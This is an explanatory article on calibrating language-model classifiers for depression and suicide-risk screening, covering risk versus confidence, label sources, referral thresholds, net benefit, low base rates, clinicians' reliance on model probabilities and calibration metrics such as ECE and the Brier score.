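# Calibration of language-model classifiers in mental-health screening: do retrieval-augmented prompting and Gaussian processes give trustworthy probabilities?

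## What does it mean for a screening probability to be calibrated?

Screening means looking among people who seem healthy for those at raised risk of a disease, to offer them further tests or treatment. This summarizes the UK National Screening Committee and World Health Organization definitions reprinted by HealthKnowledge, a British public-health teaching site. A diagnostic test, by contrast, establishes whether disease is present in people who have symptoms or have already screened positive, and treatment decisions are based on the result, according to *Screening*, a guide from Scotland's public health observatory, ScotPHO.

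The usual screening tool for depression is a short questionnaire. Researchers are now testing whether language models can identify people who may be depressed or suicidal from interview transcripts, clinical notes or social-media posts. These screening classifiers sort people into those who need further assessment and those who do not, without making a diagnosis.

Many screening classifiers give each person a probability of having the condition. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match the proportion of people who actually have it. If a classifier assigns 30% to a large group of people and about 30% of them have the condition, it is calibrated at that level. If 10% or 60% of them have it, the probability is misleading, however well the classifier performs in other respects.

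### From language model to classifier

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers can turn the model into a classifier by prompting it or fine-tuning it.

In prompting, a researcher gives the model an instruction and the person's text and collects its answer, without changing the model. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, did this with GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3 8B on 553 recorded interviews. They told the models to look for signs of a psychiatric disorder and answer only yes or no, on a single line, without explanation. This is called a zero-shot prompt because it contains no worked examples; a few-shot prompt includes a handful of labelled cases.

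Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on labelled cases. Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many groups use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The added weights are typically under 1% of the total, according to *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026). Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned models this way. They scored all their classifiers on accuracy, recall and F1 (a blend of recall and precision). These measures depend only on the yes-or-no answer, so a classifier can do well on all of them without producing a usable probability.

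A researcher can get a probability from a language model by asking it to write one down, or by reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers before it responds. If the model assigns 6% to "Yes", 14% to "No" and the rest to other words, rescaling the two answers to add up to 100% gives "Yes" a probability of 30%. *DepressLLM* (2025) compares both approaches with a third, which aggregates the probabilities of tokens that stand for scores on a depression questionnaire. None of these procedures guarantees calibration. A next-token probability predicts text, so researchers need labelled patient data to test whether it also works as a estimate of a person's chance of having the condition.

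### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a classifier ranks people with the condition above people without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. Discrimination is easy to confuse with calibration because good classifiers have both, but a model can have one without the other, as two invented examples show.

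If 20 out of 100 people are depressed and Model A assigns everyone a 20% probability of depression, it is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 20% of the people assigned that probability are depressed. But it is useless for screening, because people with and without depression get the same probability, which gives it an AUC of 0.5.

Model B assigns a 95% probability of depression to each of the 20 depressed people and 70% to each of the 80 others. Every depressed person ranks above every other person, so the AUC is 1. But the probabilities are badly calibrated. They average 75% in a group where 20% are depressed, and none of the 80 people assigned 70% is depressed. A clinic that refers everyone above 50% would refer all 100. It could fix this by raising its threshold to 80%, but only after someone had checked the probabilities against real outcomes.

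Real classifiers can closely resemble Model B. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring rules into 880 "raters" and applied each to the same 189 interviews. In their typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. Yet of every 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on a questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. The raters estimated a questionnaire total and applied a cut-off to it, so these errors were in scores rather than probabilities. But the problem is the same as Model B's, because both models ranked people well while their scores were too low for Qwen and too high for Mistral. Lin tested only models of up to 21 billion parameters, without written-out reasoning, and frontier models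 may behave differently.

Predicted probabilities can also vary too little. The best model in *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* ranked moments by risk well, with an AUC of 0.83, but its calibration slope was 4.89, where the ideal is 1. The slope compares predicted with actual risk on the log-odds scale. A slope near five means that the log-odds of actual risk varied about five times as much as the model predicted. Its probabilities were bunched towards the middle and understated the difference in risk between the safest and most dangerous moments.

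### Risk probability and confidence

A screening classifier's "probability" can mean the risk probability, which is the stated chance that the person has the condition, or the confidence, which is the stated chance that the model's label is right. With two labels and a 50% cut-off, a risk of r gives a confidence of r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, and the confidence and label together give the risk. A person with a 20% risk is labelled "not depressed" with 80% confidence, so the chance that this label is wrong equals the risk.

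For a single patient, then, the distinction hardly matters. It matters a great deal when researchers check calibration, because a check on confidence pools people at 20% risk with people at 80% risk. All of them carry a label with 80% confidence. Consider an invented model that produces only these two outputs, for 100 people each:

| Stated risk | Label | Confidence | People who have the condition | Correct labels |
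|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | not depressed | 80% | 35 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| 80% | depressed | 80% | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

Of the 200 labels, 160 are correct. That is 80%, the same as the stated confidence, so a check on confidence finds no error. But the model understates every person's risk by 15 percentage points. The errors cancel because, when risk is understated, "not depressed" labels are correct less often than the stated confidence implies and "depressed" labels are correct more often.

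Much of the literature evaluates only a model's confidence in its labels. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), a study of models that separate patients with major depression from controls, defines calibration as the match between a model's confidence and its classification accuracy. In *R-GCRED*, Saidi and Almulla (2026) switch between risk and confidence. They define their depression classifier's output as a risk, and explain that about 80% of people with a risk of 0.80 should be depressed. But their formula for expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, compares confidence with accuracy. If they applied this formula as written, their reported ECE of 0.038 measures how closely confidence matches the accuracy of the labels, and doesn't show whether the risks were calibrated. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between probability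 and outcome, does use the risk.

Confusing confidence in a label with the probability of depression can also affect screening decisions. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), a filter changed every "yes" with a confidence below 0.5 to a "no". This makes sense if a "yes" at 40% confidence means a 40% risk of depression. But then a "no" at 40% confidence means a 60% risk and should become a "yes", and the filter left those answers unchanged. A screening service needs the probability of depression because it may need to assess people whose most likely label is "not depressed".

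### What the labels stand for

A classifier is calibrated relative to a reference label, which is the answer researchers score it against. In this field, reference labels range from diagnostic interviews to the name of an internet forum, so the same probability means different things on different datasets.

| Data | What a calibrated 30% means |
|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ interviews | 30% of such people reach the cut-off on a depression questionnaire |
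| eRisk timelines | 30% of such users have written on Reddit that they have a diagnosis |
| Posts labelled by forum | 30% of such posts come from a depression forum |
| Clinical records | 30% of such patients have a diagnosis on file |

DAIC-WOZ, the standard interview set, holds 189 conversations between adults and an animated interviewer that a human operator controlled from another room. Before the interview, each participant filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that asks how often eight symptoms have occurred over the past two weeks. Each symptom scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more out of 24 counts as a positive screen. Lin reports that 57 of the 189 participants (30.2%) screened positive. Saidi and Almulla count 47 people in the official test portion, 14 of them positive.

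eRisk is a yearly competition in spotting mental-health risks from social media. Its depression data go back to Losada and Crestani, in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, who searched Reddit for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and read the matches by hand. They accepted only explicit mentions of a diagnosis; "I am depressed" did not qualify. They then removed the announcing post, so that a classifier could not simply look for it. The controls were random users, together with people who frequented the depression forum for other reasons, often because a close relative was ill. Losada and Crestani conceded that some controls may be depressed and some of the declared diagnoses false. In the 2025 edition, which Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, describe, systems received each user's discussion threads one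 at a time and had to decide after each whether to raise an alert, which was final.

The share of positives in such collections depends on how many controls the builders gather. It was 15% in Losada and Crestani's original set (137 of 892 users), 11% in the 2025 test set (102 of 909), and 8% in the Reddit collection of *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (2017), which also relies on declared diagnoses that nobody can verify. The probabilities from a classifier calibrated on one of these sets reflect that set's share of positives, and there is no reason to expect the same share among a clinic's patients.

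Labelling posts by forum takes even less work. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) labelled Reddit posts from the depression forum as positive and posts from the AdviceForTeens forum as negative. A classifier trained this way estimates which forum a post came from. Huynh and Pham, who used 46,074 posts from four mental-health forums, call such labels a proxy for anxiety-related language and not a diagnosis. They found that 69.3% of posts from the anxiety forum contain the word "anxiety" or a variant of it. A model can therefore score well, and perhaps be well calibrated, by detecting that word, but this is little help in screening people who don't yet have a name for their condition.

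Clinical records can miss cases because a diagnosis is recorded only if a clinician notices the illness. Zhu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 41 studies in which general practitioners correctly identified depression in 47.3% of cases. A classifier calibrated to such doctors' records would tend to underestimate how many patients are ill. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their labels from the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), in which a trained interviewer works through the diagnostic criteria. These labels are about as close to a diagnosis as research data get, but the interviews are expensive, so most benchmarks use less rigorous labels.

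A classifier that perfectly predicts who scores above a questionnaire cut-off can still be poorly calibrated for diagnosis, because many more people may pass the cut-off than have the disorder. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, pooled 44 studies in which 9,242 people had both a SCID diagnostic interview and a PHQ-9 score. The PHQ-9 is the PHQ-8 plus one item. Its usual cut-off of 10 classified 24.6% of them as depressed, about twice the 12.1% identified by interview.

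*Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) cites a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% each for the PHQ-9 at that cut-off, meaning that it correctly identifies 85% of people with major depression and 85% of those without it. Among 1,000 people, 121 of them with major depression, there would be about 103 true positives and 132 false positives, so only 44% of those who screen positive would have major depression. If a classifier perfectly calibrated to the questionnaire gives a patient an 80% probability of screening positive, the patient's chance of having major depression is about 36%. This assumes, as a simplification, that the patient's words add no information about the diagnosis beyond the questionnaire result.

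Scaling every probability down would not reliably fix this, because Levis and colleagues found that the gap varies too much between studies for a statistical correction in any one of them. The questionnaire and the interview also identify different people. In *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, a German survey of 4,483 adults, a stricter scoring rule for the questionnaire gave a rate of 2.7%, below the 3.9% from a diagnostic interview, but only 54.5% of the questionnaire's cases were also cases by interview. The cut-off is open to dispute too. *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression*, a validation study in Spanish primary care, found that the best balance for the PHQ-8 was at a cut-off of 7 rather than 10. A clinic that wants the probability of a diagnosis therefore has to check the classifier against diagnoses.

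### Methods for improving the probabilities

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities without changing the model, using labelled cases that the model did not train on. The simplest form, temperature scaling, divides every logit (the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p))) by one fitted number, T. This moves probabilities towards 50% if T is above 1, and towards 0% or 100% if T is below 1.

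Retrieval-augmented prompting searches a database for labelled cases or reference text relevant to the person being screened and adds them to the prompt. The search usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for similar texts or recordings.

A Gaussian process classifier infers a smooth score function from labelled cases and converts each score into a probability. It uses a kernel, a function that defines how similar any two cases are. Its uncertainty grows for cases unlike the labelled ones, so an unusual patient should receive a less extreme probability. SpeechT-RAG, a 2025 depression-detection study, combines a Gaussian process with retrieval.

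## What harm does a wrong probability do in a screening decision?

A clinic that uses a screening classifier usually offers further assessment to everyone whose predicted risk is above a set threshold. A wrong probability does harm when it puts someone on the wrong side of that threshold.

### Where the threshold comes from

A clinic can miss a person who has the condition, at a cost C_FN (for "false negative"), or refer a person who doesn't have it, at a cost C_FP ("false positive"). The costs can include suffering, distress, staff time and money, as long as both are in the same unit. If a person's true risk is r, the expected cost of not referring them is r × C_FN, and the expected cost of referring them is (1 − r) × C_FP. Referral is the cheaper choice when the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

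r > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The referral threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed case is than a needless referral. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and if it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%.

Clinicians rarely think in such ratios, but they can often answer an equivalent question. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10%, so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A depression service could ask its staff how many assessments they would be willing to do to find one person with depression.

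The right threshold for referral depends on what happens afterward. A more effective treatment lowers it, because a missed patient loses more, and a riskier or more expensive follow-up raises it. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a risk model for postpartum depression, set its threshold below 50% on the assumption that follow-up would do minimal harm at a tolerable cost. Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold where a model performs best, since it should be set from the consequences of missed cases and unnecessary follow-up before anyone looks at the model. But the formula requires the patient's true risk, and the clinic has only the model's estimate.

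### When the stated risk is too extreme or too timid

Suppose an overconfident model doubles every logit, which squares the odds. A person with a true risk of 15% has odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.176. The model squares this to 0.031, which is a probability of 3%. If the clinic refers people at a threshold of 10%, it fails to refer this person when it should. The table compares this model with an underconfident one that halves every logit.

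| True risk | Stated risk, logits doubled | Stated risk, logits halved | Right decision at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 19% | do not refer |
| 15% | 3% | 30% | refer |
| 25% | 10% | 37% | refer |
| 60% | 69% | 55% | refer |

The overconfident model gives everyone with a true risk between 10% and 25% a probability below the threshold. If 100 people each have a true risk of 15%, and a needless referral counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as nine, then referring all of them would do 85 units of harm. Referring none would do 135, because 15 people with the condition would go without an assessment.

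The underconfident model makes the opposite mistake, giving a 19% risk to people whose true risk is 5%, so the clinic refers them. Among 100 such people, referral finds five cases and sends the other 95 to an assessment they don't need. That counts as 95 units of harm, against 45 for referring nobody. If each assessment takes an hour, the clinic spends 95 hours on people who are not depressed, some of whom will have worried about the result, while people who are ill wait longer. At a 10% threshold, the clinic would refer anyone with a true risk above 1.2%.

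### Why a good AUC does not prevent this

Doubling or halving the logits keeps everyone in the same order, so neither error changes the AUC. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated but NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so a health service that chose the model with the higher AUC would have picked the worse one. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

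When the number of places is fixed, the model only needs to rank patients correctly. If a clinic offers its 30 weekly assessment slots to the 30 people with the highest scores, it will choose the same people whether the model puts their risks at 60% or 6%, provided the model distorts everyone's risk in the same way. If it overstates risk for one group, those patients will move ahead of people who are more likely to be ill. The clinic also can't judge from the ranking whether 30 slots is a sensible number, because the thirtieth person might have a true risk of 2%, or the thirty-first a true risk of 40%.

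### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how useful a model is at a given threshold. It counts the cases found and subtracts the needless referrals, weighted by how bad they are:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t), where TP is the number of people with the condition whom the clinic refers, FP is the number of needless referrals, n is the number of people screened and t is the probability threshold for referral. At a threshold of 10%, the weight t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine needless referrals cancel out one case found. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cases per 100 people screened with no needless referrals. To be worth using, a model must have a higher net benefit than both referring everyone and referring no one, since a clinic can do either without a model.

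In an invented group of 1,000 people, 400 have a true risk of 5%, 500 a risk of 15% and 100 a risk of 60%. On average, 155 of them have the condition. At a 10% threshold, a calibrated model refers the 600 people in the two higher-risk groups. A model that doubles every logit has the same AUC, 0.75, but it refers only the 100 people at 60%.

| Strategy | People referred | Cases found | Needless referrals | Net benefit |
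|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 600 | 135 | 465 | 0.083 |
| Same model, logits doubled | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.056 |
| Refer everyone | 1,000 | 155 | 845 | 0.061 |
| Refer no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Miscalibration is as harmful as finding 28 fewer cases per 1,000 people, and it makes using the model worse than referring everyone. The underconfident model, with its logits halved, would put all 1,000 people above the threshold, so it would do as well as referring everyone.

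A decision curve plots each strategy's net benefit across a range of thresholds, because clinicians and patients disagree about how to weigh a missed case against an unnecessary referral. In this example, overconfidence does no harm at a threshold of 20%, because both versions of the model refer the same 100 people, for a net benefit of 0.05. Referring everyone at that threshold does more harm than good.

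Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, ran simulations of 500,000 patients each and found that miscalibration always lowered net benefit, though less so for models with a high AUC and for thresholds close to the prevalence. Overconfident models were sometimes worse than treating everyone when the threshold was below the prevalence, and sometimes worse than treating no one when it was above. Underconfident models, whose predicted risks were too close to the average but right on average, lost some net benefit but were never worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Underconfidence is therefore the safer error if a clinic can't tell how far off its model is.

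Van Calster and Vickers give a real example, a model that predicts whether tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer is benign. The model was built on 150 patients in Norway. When tested on 315 patients in Indiana, it had an AUC of 0.77 and a calibration slope of 0.53, close to the slope of 0.5 that results from doubling every logit of a calibrated model. At thresholds up to 15%, the model was worse than classifying everyone as positive, and between 65% and 90% it was worse than classifying no one as positive. Recalibrating it on the Indiana patients removed both problems, at least for those same patients. Van Calster and Vickers also report that NICE Framingham was worse than treating no one at thresholds of about 20% and above, which includes the threshold that doctors traditionally used.

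### Suicide and low base rates

Suicide is so rare that most alarms are false even when a model is fairly accurate and its probabilities are right. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Most of the models used health records, and few used free text. In studies that followed patients over time, the models flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide and 5% of those who did not.

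The review's average suicide rate was 0.7%, or 70 deaths among 10,000 patients. At that rate, a model with these figures flags about 32 of the 70 patients who die by suicide and misses 38. It also flags about 497 people who don't die by suicide, so its positive predictive value, the proportion of its alarms that are correct, is only 6%.

The same test does much better where the outcome is more common. Spittal and colleagues calculated this for a test that flags people with the outcome 10 times as often as people without it, a ratio about as good as the best pooled result in their review.

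| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The problem can be hard to see in studies that include a far higher share of cases than a clinic would see. Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction*, asked GPT-4 to predict which patients of an online clinic would report suicidal thoughts with a plan, based on short descriptions the patients had written of their own problems. The main test used 140 patients who reported this at intake and 200 who never reported suicidal thoughts, so 41% were positive. GPT-4 caught 62% of the positives and correctly cleared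 71% of the others, and 60% of its alarms were correct. If only 5% of patients had such a plan and GPT-4 was otherwise just as accurate, about 10% of its alarms would be correct. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better model's alarms would also be correct less often if fewer patients had such a plan.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They argue that expensive services would mostly go to the wrong people, while the algorithms would label more than half of those who later harm themselves or die by suicide as low risk. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now also advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide or guide care.

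A low positive predictive value doesn't by itself rule out acting on an alarm. If alarms are right 6% of the time, there are about 16 false alarms for each true one, so acting is worthwhile if a missed case is more than about 16 times as bad as a needless intervention. Many people would accept that ratio for a friendly phone call, but far fewer would for a psychiatric admission. To decide, they need to know that the risk is 6%. A "high risk" label leaves out that number, and a model that doubled its logits would give it as 0.4%. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* reports that one hospital system's live model was miscalibrated at first and improved after recalibration.

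The alternative to a model is usually a clinician's judgement, which also has problems. The main study of this is *Clinician Suicide Risk Assessment for Prediction of Suicide Attempt* (Bentley, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA Psychiatry, 2025), which Nonacs (2025) summarises in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk*. At 12 hospitals, 2,577 clinicians rated the suicide risk of 89,957 patients as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers checked which patients came to an emergency department after a suicide attempt within the next 90 days, and trained models on the 87 items clinicians recorded during the assessments.

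| Setting | Attempts within 90 days | AUC, clinicians' rating | AUC, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The models ranked patients better than the clinicians did in every setting, using information the clinicians had collected. But in a review that includes this study, Spittal and colleagues put the positive predictive value at 2.2% for attempts within 180 days, which means about 98 of every 100 alarms would be false.

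### How clinicians respond to a stated probability

A clinician often sees the model's output before anyone acts on it, and could overrule a wrong probability. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found only two that tested the effect of showing clinicians the AI's certainty. Neither was about mental health. In one, on detecting heart attacks from electrocardiograms, showing the certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when that certainty was high. Jackson and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly.

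*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports a small breast cancer experiment in which 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, saw ultrasound images with suggestions from a model that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores increased the clinicians' trust and made them rely on the model too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the model. Trusting high scores more than low ones is reasonable if the scores are calibrated, but it means that an overconfident model will make clinicians less cautious in the cases where they need to be careful.

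The most relevant study in psychiatry concerns treatment rather than screening. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Some cases included a recommendation attributed to a machine-learning model. Both good and bad recommendations showed a predicted 70% to 80% chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months. On a scale from 0 to 1 set by an expert panel, the clinicians' choices scored 0.357 without advice, 0.299 with bad advice and 0.384 with good advice. The improvement with good advice was not statistically significant. The clinicians were about equally confident in all three conditions. Because the displayed probabilities varied little, the experiment didn't test whether a lower probability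 would have made clinicians less likely to follow bad advice.

Wrong advice from an AI can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, and their confidence did not track whether the AI was right.

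Other clinicians rarely change their answers to match the AI's. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. This helped protect their patients from the AI's mistakes, but it also meant the dermatologists gained very little from using it.

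Asking clinicians to overrule the model only when they feel sure assumes that they are right more often when they feel sure. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* tested this with therapists who predicted which of their patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were right 63% of the time and a model 67%, with no evidence that therapists were more accurate when more confident.

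## How is calibration error measured, and how many patients does it take?

To check calibration, researchers find many patients with similar stated risks and compare those risks with the share who have the condition. They need many patients because each one either has the condition or doesn't, so a single outcome can't show whether a stated risk of 30% was right. The measures below compare stated risks with outcomes in different ways, and all of them become unreliable when there are too few patients.

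### The reliability diagram and the ECE

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, puts the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the condition on the vertical axis. The simplest version sorts people into bins by stated risk and plots one point for each bin. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The classifier overstated the risk in bins whose points fall below the diagonal and understated it in bins whose points fall above.

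Suppose a classifier screens 200 people, 35 of whom are depressed, and gives each person one of five risks:

| Stated risk | People | Cases | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| 0.40 | 25 | 7 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| 0.60 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

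The ECE is the total of the last column:

ECE = sum over bins of (people in bin / all people) × |average stated risk − observed frequency|

The ECE here is only 0.07, even though just six of the ten people whom the classifier put at 90% were depressed. Those ten people are 5% of the sample, so they have little effect on the ECE. Even if none of them had been depressed, it would have risen only to 0.10. Most people in a screening programme are at low risk, so the ECE mainly measures calibration for them rather than for the people a clinic would call first.

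The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.30 in this example. It reflects the problem in the top bin, but it depends on a single bin, often one with very few people. Here the top bin has six cases among ten people, so the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 26% to 88%. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, ten people with a predicted probability of 90% would include six or fewer cases in only about one test in 80. The error is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 0.30.

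Neither number gives the direction of the errors. The diagram shows that this classifier understates the risk in the bottom bin and overstates it in the other four.

### Risks that are too high, or too extreme

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration.

The loosest is mean calibration, where the average stated risk equals the prevalence. The risks in the table add up to 43 expected cases, but there were 35, so the ratio of observed to expected cases is 0.81. A ratio below 1 means that the risks are too high overall. The calibration intercept measures the same error on the logit scale, as the amount to add to every logit so that the expected number of cases matches the observed number. Here it is −0.37.

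Weak calibration also requires the predicted risks to have the right spread. Researchers measure this with the slope of a logistic regression of the outcomes on the classifier's logits. In this example the slope is 0.58, below the ideal of 1, so the predicted risks are too extreme. Adding the same amount to every logit would correct the average risk but leave the low risks too low and the high ones too high.

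The intercept and slope describe only an overall shift and stretch in the predicted risks. A classifier that overstated risks near 20%, understated them near 50% and overstated them again near 80% could still have a slope close to 1 and an intercept close to 0. Moderate calibration rules out such errors because it requires the observed frequency to match the predicted risk at every level. The reliability diagram and the ECE both test for moderate calibration.

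Strong calibration requires predicted risks to match observed rates for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in practice. Researchers can partly test for it by drawing a separate diagram for each group. If a classifier overstates men's risk by ten percentage points and understates women's by ten, a diagram that pools equal numbers of both can look perfect.

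### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated risk and outcome, and it needs no bins. A depressed person given a 90% risk adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the total, and a person given the same risk who isn't depressed adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. For the 200 people above, the score is 0.136.

That Brier score is hard to interpret without the prevalence. A model that gave everyone in this group a probability of 17.5%, the prevalence, would score 0.144. Stating the prevalence would score 0.25 where half the people are ill and 0.09 where a tenth are, so a score of 0.09 is impressive in the first case but no better than stating the prevalence in the second. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by comparing the model with one that always states the prevalence. It is 0 if the two do equally well and 1 if the model is perfect. The example classifier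 scores 0.06.

The Brier score can also be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

0.1358 = 0.1444 − 0.0188 + 0.0102

Uncertainty is the prevalence times one minus the prevalence, which is the score a classifier would get by stating the prevalence as everyone's risk. Resolution is the average squared difference between each bin's observed frequency and the prevalence, and it grows as the classifier gets better at separating ill people from healthy ones. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each bin's stated risk and its observed frequency. It is usually called "reliability", which is confusing because lower is better. Both averages weight bins by size, and the split is exact if everyone in a bin has the same stated risk.

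In this example, miscalibration cancels more than half of the benefit of separating higher-risk from lower-risk people. Correcting the probabilities without improving the ranking would raise the scaled Brier score from 0.06 to 0.13. If a paper reports only the total score, readers can't tell whether the model ranks people badly or gives poorly calibrated probabilities.

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If a model gives a 90% probability of illness to someone who is well, p is 0.1 and the penalty is 2.3. At 99% the penalty is 4.6, and at 100% it is infinite. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.81, 0.98 and 1. Log loss is therefore better at detecting a model that occasionally assigns near-certain probabilities to the wrong outcome, but a handful of such cases can dominate the result. The example classifier's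 log loss is 0.44, against 0.46 for always predicting the prevalence.

### A calibration error of zero can be worthless

Suppose 10% of people in a group are depressed, and a model labels everyone "not depressed" with 90% confidence. Its confidence has an ECE of zero because exactly 90% of its labels are right, even though it misses everyone who is depressed.

Checking the risk probability instead doesn't help. Like Model A, this model gives everyone the prevalence as their risk, so its ECE is again zero. Its scaled Brier score is also zero, which is a bad result on that measure.

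A measure is proper if the true probabilities get the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other probabilities score as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. For a person with a true risk of 30%, the expected penalty for stating q is 0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q², which is lowest at q = 30%. The ECE is not strictly proper, although Van Calster and colleagues list it as such, because a model that gives everyone the prevalence has the same ideal ECE as one that gives each person's true risk. A low ECE is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the model can distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

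Accuracy and F1, the usual scores in this field, can get worse when the probabilities get better. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and found that it understated the risk. They then recalibrated it on the same women, so the results in the second column below are optimistic.

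| Measure | Before recalibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed / expected cases | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 at a 10% threshold | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration raised the predicted risks, so more women crossed the 10% threshold. The model detected 98% of the malignant tumours, up from 95%, but correctly identified 42% of the benign ones, down from 64%. Accuracy fell because accuracy gives false alarms and missed cancers equal weight, whereas a 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad. A researcher who chose between the two versions by accuracy or F1 would pick the original version, even though its probabilities were worse.

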